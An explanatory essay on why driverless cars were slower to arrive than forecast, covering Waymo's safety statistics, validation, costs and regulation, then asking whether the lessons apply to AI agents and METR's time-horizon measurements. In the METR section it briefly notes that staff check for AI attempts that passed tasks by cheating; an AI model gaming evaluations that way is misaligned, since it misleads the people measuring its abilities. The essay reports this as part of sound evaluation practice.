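A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. That assumes no deaths; a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a car five times as safe as human drivers would have only a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

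Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far longer, because testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed for an 80% chance of showing that a car is safer than human drivers if it has 20% fewer failures than they do. The times in the table are for the same 100 cars.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
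|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A car with 20% fewer failures is safer than people | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The more a driverless car reduces deaths, the fewer miles it takes to prove the improvement. Proving a 5% reduction would take 215 billion miles, while the same kind of test would take only about 580 million miles for an 80% reduction.

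The time needed also depends on the fleet's size. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that the company would need perhaps 20 years at that rate without a death to show that its cars were no worse than the average American driver. Waymo now gives ten times as many rides, and by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

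### Why old miles may not count

RAND's formula assumes the car stays the same throughout the test, but developers keep changing the software, the vehicles and the service area. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Koopman says companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might be responsible.

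Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, arguing that smaller groups would give less statistical power and that recent miles make up most of the total anyway. Its total at the end of 2025 was 170.7 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If it reset the count with every release, each release would need 16 months at that rate without a death to pass RAND's easiest test.

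Injury crashes would reveal a bad release much sooner. At the rates Waymo publishes, its cars have about 11 injury crashes in 17 million miles, while human drivers would have more than 60. A release that drove no better than people would therefore be noticeable within weeks, but only after it had hurt someone.

Expanding to a new city raises the same difficulty. The cities in Waymo's analysis get little or no snow, so their record is a poor guide to how safe the cars will be in winter in Denver, one of Waymo's newer cities.

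Other evidence can reduce the number of miles needed. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, criticises the RAND approach for ignoring everything about a car except its mileage. Developers have reasons for confidence before a road test, and the miles add to them. The conclusion still depends heavily on that earlier evidence. Suppose a car's death rate is either a fifth of the human rate or twice the human rate. A car with the lower rate is about seven times as likely to drive a hundred million miles without a death. After seeing that record, someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should be 88% sure that the car has the lower one, but someone who started at 10% should be only 44% sure.

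### Substitutes for test miles

Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies to road testing. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react. This is good evidence that the cars avoid fatal human mistakes. But people caused all of these crashes, so the test cannot reveal mistakes that only software would make, such as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

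In a scenario test, engineers set up a conflict, such as a child running into the road, and see how the car responds. Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the hazard, a stricter standard than the average driver. But engineers can't convert the results into a crash rate unless they know how often each conflict occurs, and they may choose the wrong conflicts to test. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of crashes and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for people.

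Counting injuries or airbag deployments instead of deaths gives results after a few million miles. But deaths may not fall in proportion to injuries. Liu suspects, for example, that robotaxi passengers wear seat belts less often, which would make a given crash deadlier.

A company can also write a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about the car's safety to evidence. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, lists what such an argument should cover but doesn't set a maximum crash rate. Waymo checks every release against its own acceptance criteria and uses a safety case to justify the decision to release it. The company that wants to launch the car therefore decides how safe it has to be. A careful argument can still miss serious faults. Waymo used this process to approve software that drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes.

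### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over its 271.3 million driverless miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had. Crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent, with about three where human drivers would have had 58.

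Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It then raises the figure for injury crashes, because a federal study estimated that 32% of them never reach police records. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

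The comparison also has to count crashed vehicles, not collisions. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one collision per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100. Waymo's mileage includes only the miles its own cars drive, not those of the vehicles they collide with, so dividing human collisions by all human miles would make Waymo look worse than it is.

The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and may have been partly at fault. The car struck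 a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour.

Peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers found similar reductions over shorter distances. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, covering 7.1 million miles, found a smaller reduction of 55% in all police-reported crashes.

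A study with the insurer Swiss Re tested whether Waymo's lower rate of injury claims is due merely to its having new cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent-model cars.

The most important outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group. The institute reviewed the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

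One analysis found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo's own analysis found 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both results could be right, because the two analyses count different crashes and Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the districts it serves. But the estimate of how much safer the cars are in that city depends heavily on which analysis a reader uses.

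### What critics dispute

Liu told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and didn't have the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that anyone can download Waymo's crash records. IIHS's study, published six months later, answers much of Liu's complaint, although it still relied on Waymo for the mileage. No federal rule requires companies to report how far they drive, and Waymo's competitors don't publish enough for a comparison. Waymo's results therefore don't show that Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis are safe.

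Koopman points out that Waymo's cars in California are empty for about half their miles, which could lower the injury rate because fewer people are on board to be hurt. But airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82%.

Comparisons with professional drivers are less settled. In July 2026, Nessen (2026) covered a report that rated Waymo worse than New York's for-hire drivers on serious crashes. The researchers later retracted the report's safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data.

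Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out some harm. It excludes crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police data on human drivers exclude untouched vehicles too. It also excludes all freeway crashes. In October 2025, for example, a Waymo entered a freeway by mistake and stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

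### What the record shows about deaths

By September 2025, Waymo had driven 127 million miles, and two people had died in crashes involving its cars. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider.

Whether Waymo looks safer than human drivers depends on how the deaths in the two fatal crashes involving its cars are counted. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got one death every 64 million miles, worse than the human average of about one every 80 million. The Argument objected that this counts each death entirely against Waymo, while the human average spreads it over the miles of every vehicle in the crash. It calculated that human drivers are involved in a fatal crash every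 56 million miles, which makes Waymo slightly better. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved. That gives Waymo a third of one death and a seventh of the other, or one death every 270 million miles, which would make it more than three times as safe as the human average.

Waymo's mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a record with no deaths. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports another death in Dallas in August 2026, after a car knocked a man into a Waymo coming the other way. If these are the only three fatal crashes, and human drivers have one every 56 million miles, Waymo needs about 434 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. At 17 million miles a month, and with no more fatal crashes, it would get there in spring 2027. Koopman thinks a clear comparison needs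 about 2 billion miles.

Waymo agrees that its cars have driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. But their rate of serious injuries is much lower than that of human drivers, so their death rate is probably lower too on the streets they have served.

### Permission in stages

Kalra and Paddock expected the cars' safety to still be uncertain when they went on sale, so they recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. California's system is somewhat similar. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, while the Public Utilities Commission controls passenger service and fares.

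In June 2023, Waymo could charge fares in San Francisco only with a safety driver in the car, while Cruise could charge overnight in parts of the city, according to Fortune (2023). City officials had asked for a more gradual expansion, but in August the commission voted to lift these limits. New York has been more cautious. It gave Waymo a permit to test with a safety driver, which expired in March 2026, according to Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*

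Deploying driverless cars in stages limits the damage a bad system can do, but a small stage produces little evidence of safety. Waymo drove about 70,000 miles without a driver in San Francisco in 2022, according to IIHS. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have averaged about half an injury crash over that distance, so even a perfect record would not have shown that the cars were safer than human drivers. Regulators had to rely on the companies' tests and explanations, and were ready to withdraw permission if things went wrong. They withdrew Cruise's permission two months after the vote.

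### Did validation delay the cars?

When Waymo opened to the public in October 2020, it relied on simulation, supervised driving and its own judgment. It can't have been waiting for statistical proof of safety, because it drove only about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix that year, less than a three-thousandth of the distance RAND calculated for deaths and about a fiftieth of the distance for injuries.

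Several of the forecasts were missed because the cars were not good enough. Tesla owners still have to correct the driving software, so a faster way of proving safety would not have let Musk keep his promise of complete autonomy by 2017. Cruise had permission for a citywide service and lost it after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

Validation probably slowed Waymo's expansion after 2020. The company added miles and cities gradually, and Koopman later thought this caution had made it look smarter than its faster rivals. But caution does harm if the cars are already safer than people. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Waymo's cars had driven too little by 2020, however, for anyone to tell from the crash record whether they were already that safe.

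By October 2023, after 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo had strong evidence that its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places it served. So a lack of evidence can't explain why Waymo took almost three more years to open to everyone in ten cities, except where new roads, weather or vehicles required new tests.

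## How much of the delay had other causes?

Causes unrelated to teaching cars to drive probably account for up to three years of the delay in some cities, and for much of the shortage of companies offering rides. They don't explain why Waymo, which had a rich parent company and started in a state with permissive rules, opened its first service only in 2020 and stayed small for years afterwards. One way to weigh each cause is to find a company or place it largely didn't affect and check whether driverless cars arrived on time in that case.

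### Money

Three large American projects lost their funding. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020 in a deal that valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion a year earlier, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). In October 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which they jointly controlled. General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in 2024 after investing more than $10 billion, as Shepardson and Eckert report in *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*.

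Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo and explained its decision on an earnings call (Ford, 2022). Its chief executive, Jim Farley, cited an estimate that companies had invested more than $100 billion in level 4 driving, and said nobody had found a profitable business model at scale. CBS News reported that Argo had been unable to attract more investors. But Ford held $32 billion in cash, and its finance chief denied that Ford was short of capital. Doug Field, who led Ford's technology development, thought the scarce resource was talented engineers. Ford expected profitable level 4 services to take at least five more years, and it could earn money sooner from driver assistance.

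In these cases, slow progress probably caused the loss of funding more than the reverse. Alphabet funded Waymo throughout, but Waymo still took until 2026 to open to everyone in ten cities. Cruise had plenty of money when it lost its permit. The closures probably slowed widespread use, though, because they left Waymo to expand almost alone.

### Cost per ride

A robotaxi saves a driver's wages but adds other costs. Brooks predicts that the rate of human intervention will decide whether robotaxi services make a profit. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) allows a rough estimate of the staff time involved. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is 11,760 hours of staff time a week, or less than two minutes per ride.

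Fortune (2026) describes a delivery driver in Atlanta who was offered $11.25 to close a door that a passenger had left open. The table combines these figures with assumed wages, an assumed vehicle price and the 16 trips a day that each Waymo car now averages.

| Item | Basis | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistants | 70 on duty, at an assumed $20 an hour | $0.59 |
| Closing doors | $11.25 a time, assumed for one ride in 100 | $0.11 |
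| The car and its sensors | An assumed $100,000, spread over five years | $3.42 |
| For comparison, a human driver | 20 minutes at an assumed $20 an hour | $6.67 |

On these assumptions, the price of the car matters much more than remote assistance. The table leaves out cleaning, charging, repairs, towing and software development, so it can't show whether Waymo makes a profit.

Judging by the staffing figures, the cars also seem to request help more often than California's data show. If they stopped for assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, as they did in California later in 2026, each assistant would handle fewer than two stops an hour. Either the staff had a lot of spare time, or they also answered many requests from cars that kept moving. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose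 how often remote staff step in.

Tesla planned to use cars that customers had already paid for, which would have spared it most of the cost of vehicles. If cost had been the main obstacle, Tesla should have expanded first, but in mid-2026 its taxis still needed a person on board or a chase car. High costs may have slowed Waymo's growth after 2020, but they can't explain why Tesla's much cheaper cars were not ready.

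### The San Francisco power cut

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 shows that a self-driving service that needs few staff on a normal day can suddenly need many. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. A Waymo director testified, in a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that the company's cars at first treated the dark junctions as four-way stops and carried on. As the outage continued into the evening, more of the cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

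During the December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but also stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Some accounts describe these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) puts Waymo's fleet in the city at only about 1,000. *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (KQED, 2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. The county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) found that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the outage.

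Brooks concluded that Waymo didn't have enough staff on duty. Yet if each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, 70 people could have handled them all in 100 minutes. The problem was that the requests came in a burst, and a car waiting for an answer blocks the cars behind it, which may then need help too. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make such delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, so some cars may have been unable to reach anyone.

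On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times, so a small team can answer requests from thousands of them. In a power cut, flood or earthquake, many cars need help at once, and hiring staff in proportion to the fleet doesn't solve that problem. A company must either pay for staff who are usually idle or make the cars need less help. Waymo has mostly done the latter. It can now send information about an outage to the whole fleet, so that cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting help.

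Smith adds that a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for help is arguably level 3, because a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state by itself. This gives some support to Brooks's view that robotaxis fall short of level 4, but only for cars that stop this way.

The outage came too late to explain any of the missed deadlines before 2026, and it didn't stop Waymo from expanding quickly afterwards. But it shows why a service that works with a few hundred cars may need redesigning before it can run thousands.

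### The pandemic

Christiano thinks the pandemic was a major setback for ride-hailing. It cut Uber's revenue sharply, and Canadian Manufacturing's *Uber, hard hit by pandemic, sells its robot vehicle division* presents the sale to Aurora as a way to reach profit sooner. But Uber's disengagement rate shows its cars were already far behind Waymo's in 2018. Musk's 2017 deadline had also passed well before the pandemic, and Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix during it.

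Trucks provide another comparison, since freight companies don't depend on people's willingness to share a car and have no passengers to leave doors open or make a mess. If such problems had caused most of the delay, driverless trucks should have arrived before robotaxis. But Aurora's first driverless freight runs began in 2025, almost five years after Waymo's public service. The comparison is imperfect because trucks are heavier, need longer to stop and spend more time on freeways. The pandemic, another possible cause, probably delayed the industry by no more than a year or two.

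### Rules and public hostility

Arizona had a public driverless service in October 2020, but California did not let companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. California's rules can therefore account for at most about three years of delay there, and probably less, because San Francisco's streets are harder to drive on than Phoenix's suburbs and Waymo needed time to prepare for them.

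Rules were not the main obstacle everywhere, or Waymo would have spread quickly through permissive states while it waited for California. It opened in Texas only in 2025, although the state's rules had been permissive for years, and most of its rides are still in California, where the rules are strict. Rules matter more in New York, which still has no driverless service.

Strong local opposition did not prevent the expansion of driverless services in San Francisco. Activists disabled cars by placing traffic cones on them, and the fire chief complained in 2023 of 66 incidents in a little over a year, including some in which cars ran over hoses or blocked fire engines, according to Fortune (2023). The state approved the expansion a few weeks later because California gives its cities little power over driverless cars. Cruise lost its permission after a crash, not because of the protests. Hostility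 could still delay services where local politicians have more control.

China has a different government, and several of its cities actively encourage driverless vehicles. Its robotaxi companies have largely let partners bear the cost of owning and running the cars, according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). More than 1,500 vehicles have driven over 70 million kilometres in a special zone in Beijing, according to the state-run Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). That is about 43 million miles, a sixth of Waymo's driverless total, and it includes delivery vehicles and street sweepers.

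The Chinese authorities can also withdraw their support quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan and trapped some passengers for up to two hours. The police suspected a system failure. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that the authorities then stopped issuing new licences, which halted expansion by Baidu's competitors too. San Francisco, by contrast, held a hearing after its own traffic jam.

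Despite these differences, robotaxi services in the two countries have grown to a similar size at about the same time. This is evidence against any explanation that depends on American regulators, cities or wages. Both industries use the same basic technology, and both had to make it reliable enough to remove the driver.

### Computing power inside the car

A self-driving car has to carry its own computer, because communicating with a distant one would take too long for urgent decisions. The typical delay between a Waymo car and the company's American staff is 150 milliseconds each way, and a car going 30 miles per hour travels about 13 feet during the signal's round trip.

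A commenter on Christiano's *Self-driving car bets* estimated how much power use limits the computing a Tesla can do on board. Its self-driving chip used about 36 watts, or 0.36 kilowatt-hours in ten hours of driving, which is about 0.7% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. At the same efficiency, ten times the computing power would use 6 to 7% of the battery, and a hundred times would use about 65%. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the limit loosens over time. The commenter suspected that the price of the chips might matter more than their power use.

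Ford listed software that runs on limited computing power among the unsolved problems of level 4 driving. Limited onboard computing also helps to explain Tesla's broken promises about existing cars, since many of them have a computer with far less memory bandwidth than its successor. It is a less convincing explanation for robotaxi delays, because an operator that saves a driver's wages can afford a more expensive computer and accept an extra stop to recharge. The best driving models in Waymo's scaling study were also much smaller than comparable language models, so driving may need less onboard computing than a comparison with chatbots suggests.

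### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks thinks slow deployment is normal and needs no special explanation. In an essay of August 2026, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he separates four processes:

- A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- Hype can go from almost nothing to advertisements on every bus within a year.
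- Deployment at scale typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of continuous deployment at scale.

Brooks gives practical reasons for slow deployment. Businesses wait to see how a product works for others, or don't want to change how they operate. Hardware makers must also build supply chains and customer support.

The 20-year figure for software is too high as a general rule. WhatsApp appeared in 2009 and had a billion users by early 2016. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years. Brooks could answer that installing an app is much easier than reorganising a company around new software. His reasons do mostly concern companies, but the claim would then cover only software that requires such reorganisation.

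Brooks's main example also depends on the endpoint he chose. He counts from the start of Linux, a free operating system, in 1991 to its adoption by Microsoft in 2012. Microsoft was Linux's chief rival and had good reason to adopt it late. Google was already running on Linux in the late 1990s. When a reader suggested that adoption was getting faster, Brooks dismissed this as "this time is different" thinking, but offered no data on adoption times.

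Brooks himself provides one of the best counterexamples for hardware. Total launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year for eight years, a rate he had not foreseen and calls very high for a complex technology. Waymo's fleet has recently doubled every year, though from a much smaller base.

For driverless cars, the 20-year rule gives very different dates depending on when deployment is taken to have begun. Counting from the Urban Challenge, the US government's 2007 race for driverless cars, gives 2027, while counting from Waymo's first public service in 2020 gives 2040. Brooks's reasons also only partly fit robotaxis. Passengers don't have to reorganise anything to take a ride. The slow part has been supplying cars that work, along with the depots and staff to run them.

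### Why companies named early dates

A company can create a delay by forecasting too early a date. General Motors had strong reasons to be optimistic. Its plan to double revenue by 2030 relied partly on $50 billion from Cruise, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. A later date for robotaxis would have undercut what it had told investors. Start-ups also needed to raise money, and Ford's account of Argo mentions an attempt to reach the public markets. If engineers were as scarce as Field believed, a bold date may also have helped companies recruit them.

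Missing a date did a company fairly little harm when its rivals had missed theirs too. Someone who privately expected a service in 2026 could therefore gain by announcing 2020. Incentives can't fully explain the optimistic forecasts, because Foxx was also very optimistic and had no cars to sell, though the companies he visited may have influenced him.

The size of the delay depends heavily on which forecast is used. In 2015, established carmakers generally expected driverless cars between 2025 and 2030. They had a financial reason to expect slow change, since they made their money from ordinary cars. By their dates, a robotaxi service in 14 cities in 2026 is roughly on schedule, and a driverless car that people can own would not be late until after 2030.

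## Does the lesson apply to language models and software agents?

The lesson applies best to work in which nobody can catch an AI's mistake before it does harm. In much programming and office work, someone can catch the mistake in time, so AI can be useful there long before anyone would trust it unsupervised. The main candidates for programming and office work are agents, which are language models that use tools such as a code editor or a web browser to carry out a task in many steps.

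### Karpathy's case for a decade

In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy predicted that agents would need about ten years to work properly. His test was whether an employer would give an agent the work of an employee or an intern. He thought employers weren't doing this because agents weren't intelligent enough, struggled to operate a computer and forgot what people told them. He based the ten-year estimate on intuition, after about 15 years of watching other people's AI predictions.

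People often explain the slow arrival of driverless cars by pointing out that their mistakes can kill. Karpathy answered that mistakes in production software, the code that real customers depend on, can also do serious harm. One mistake can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He made an exception for "vibe coding", in which someone has an AI write a casual program and barely looks at the code. He also thought general programming was in some ways harder than driving, because driving is only one of the thousands of things people do.

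Karpathy had recently encountered an example of the long tail in his own work, while writing nanochat, an 8,000-line program with everything needed to build a small chatbot. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that agents could write the routine parts but kept trying to restore the usual method where Karpathy had deliberately departed from it.

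He also expected AI software to face other obstacles that self-driving cars had faced, including legal liability, insurance, public hostility and hidden human helpers. But he agreed with Patel that software should spread much faster than cars, since a company can run another copy of a model without building another vehicle.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change even if agents improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to reorganise their buildings and work. Narayanan and Kapoor treat progress in AI methods, product development and adoption as separate processes, and they expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

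This describes driverless cars well, but some people have adopted agents very quickly. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). But researchers at an AI company are among the people most likely to adopt agents early, so their habits are a poor guide to how quickly hospitals or banks will adopt them.

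### Replies to the comparison with driving

Christiano thinks people who expect reliability to hold back AI generally are relying too much on the example of driving, since few jobs depend as heavily on vigilance. In many other jobs, exceptional moments matter because they are opportunities. A researcher can have a good career with one excellent idea for every nine bad ones, whereas a driver has to handle almost every junction safely.

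After losing his bets, he became somewhat more willing to trust sceptics. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. That is about the probability he thought he should have given to driverless services in ten cities. People who worked on cars thought 30% was too high for driverless services, while the AI researchers he most respected thought it was too low for AI. This is some evidence that the two cases differ, although he chose which researchers to respect, and people who build AI may be too optimistic about it.

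Christiano also doubts that driving is an easier problem than engineering or science. He cites Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers can match adults at chess or algebra more easily than a small child at seeing and moving. The usual explanation is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them effortlessly and underestimate their difficulty. If driving relies mostly on these old abilities, Brooks's argument that AGI must wait for driverless cars is little help in predicting when AI will automate programming.

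The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took this further in *AGI is easier than robotaxis* (2023). Some practical differences favour his conclusion. A robotaxi service needs a computer that fits in the car, a fleet that somebody has to build and clean, and a permit before its first paid ride. An AI company can run a far larger model in a data centre and use it for its own research on the day training finishes, even if the model still makes mistakes. However, Waymo opened to the public two years before ChatGPT appeared, so robotaxis came first if one small service counts. It is still undecided whether AGI will arrive before robotaxis are in wide use.

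Mowshowitz objected mainly to Karpathy's ten-year estimate. He called ten years an eternity for agents, but found the estimate less strange if Karpathy meant full AGI. Karpathy expected future progress to resemble past progress, with improvements needed in every part of the system. Mowshowitz replied that companies can make up for a weak part by spending more on the others, and that AI was already speeding up AI research. But he accepted agents' trouble with unfamiliar code as evidence for a longer timeline.

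There is now some evidence that progress has accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If Karpathy's decade assumed the old pace, doubling that pace would cut the wait to five years. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

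### Is a part-reliable assistant useful?

Agents can save time even when they often fail. Suppose a task takes a person time T, and that instructing an agent and checking its work takes a fraction c of that time. The agent succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the person does the whole task. The expected time is then

T × (c + 1 − p)

which is less than T whenever p is greater than c.

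OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. At that rate, if a person spends half an hour instructing the agent and checking its work, and does the task themselves when the agent fails, a three-hour task would take them an expected 127 minutes instead of 180.

With driver assistance, c is 1 because the driver has to watch the road for the whole journey. No success rate below 100% saves any of the driver's time. People still buy these features, so partly reliable driving software has some value, but it saves no labour until the driver can stop watching. A programmer, by contrast, can let an agent work alone for an hour and inspect the result afterwards.

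An experiment supports the claim that better assistants save time well before they are fully reliable. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that trains a language model further. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The trial was small, used a single task, and had no group working without an assistant. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep its coding agents, but the choice was hypothetical.

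The formula assumes that the person catches every failure, which is optimistic for subtle mistakes. If the agent's success rate rose to 99%, the three-hour task would still take 32 minutes of a person's time, 30 of them spent instructing the agent and checking its work. Saving most of that time would raise the same problem as driverless cars, because the employer would have to stop checking, much as Waymo had to remove the safety driver.

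### What METR's software study measures

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A long task might be to debug a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. METR measures a task's length by having people attempt it and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average. Each AI gets tools and six attempts at every task. A program grades the results, and METR staff look for attempts that passed by cheating.

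The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, but growth has since sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Growth in METR's 2026 update was tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a large share of their computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

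By early 2026, the leading models were becoming too good for METR's test. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra reports. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's November update shows how far models lag on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. It also reported that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

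### How long does it take to get from 50% to 99%?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of METR's results in 2025. An agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long the work takes a person. Its chance of surviving a whole task then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

P = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The longest task an agent can complete with probability P is therefore

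t = h × log₂(1/P)

For 99% success, t is 0.0145h, or about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. An agent's 99% horizon must therefore double about 6.1 times (log₂ 69) to reach its current 50% horizon. The table shows how long this and other improvements take if horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace.

| Success rate | Task length as a share of the 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if doubling takes 4 months | 7 months | 20 months |
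|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months | 2.7 years |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 2.7 | 11 months | 1.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 2.0 years | 3.6 years | 10.2 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 3.1 years | 5.5 years | 15.7 years |

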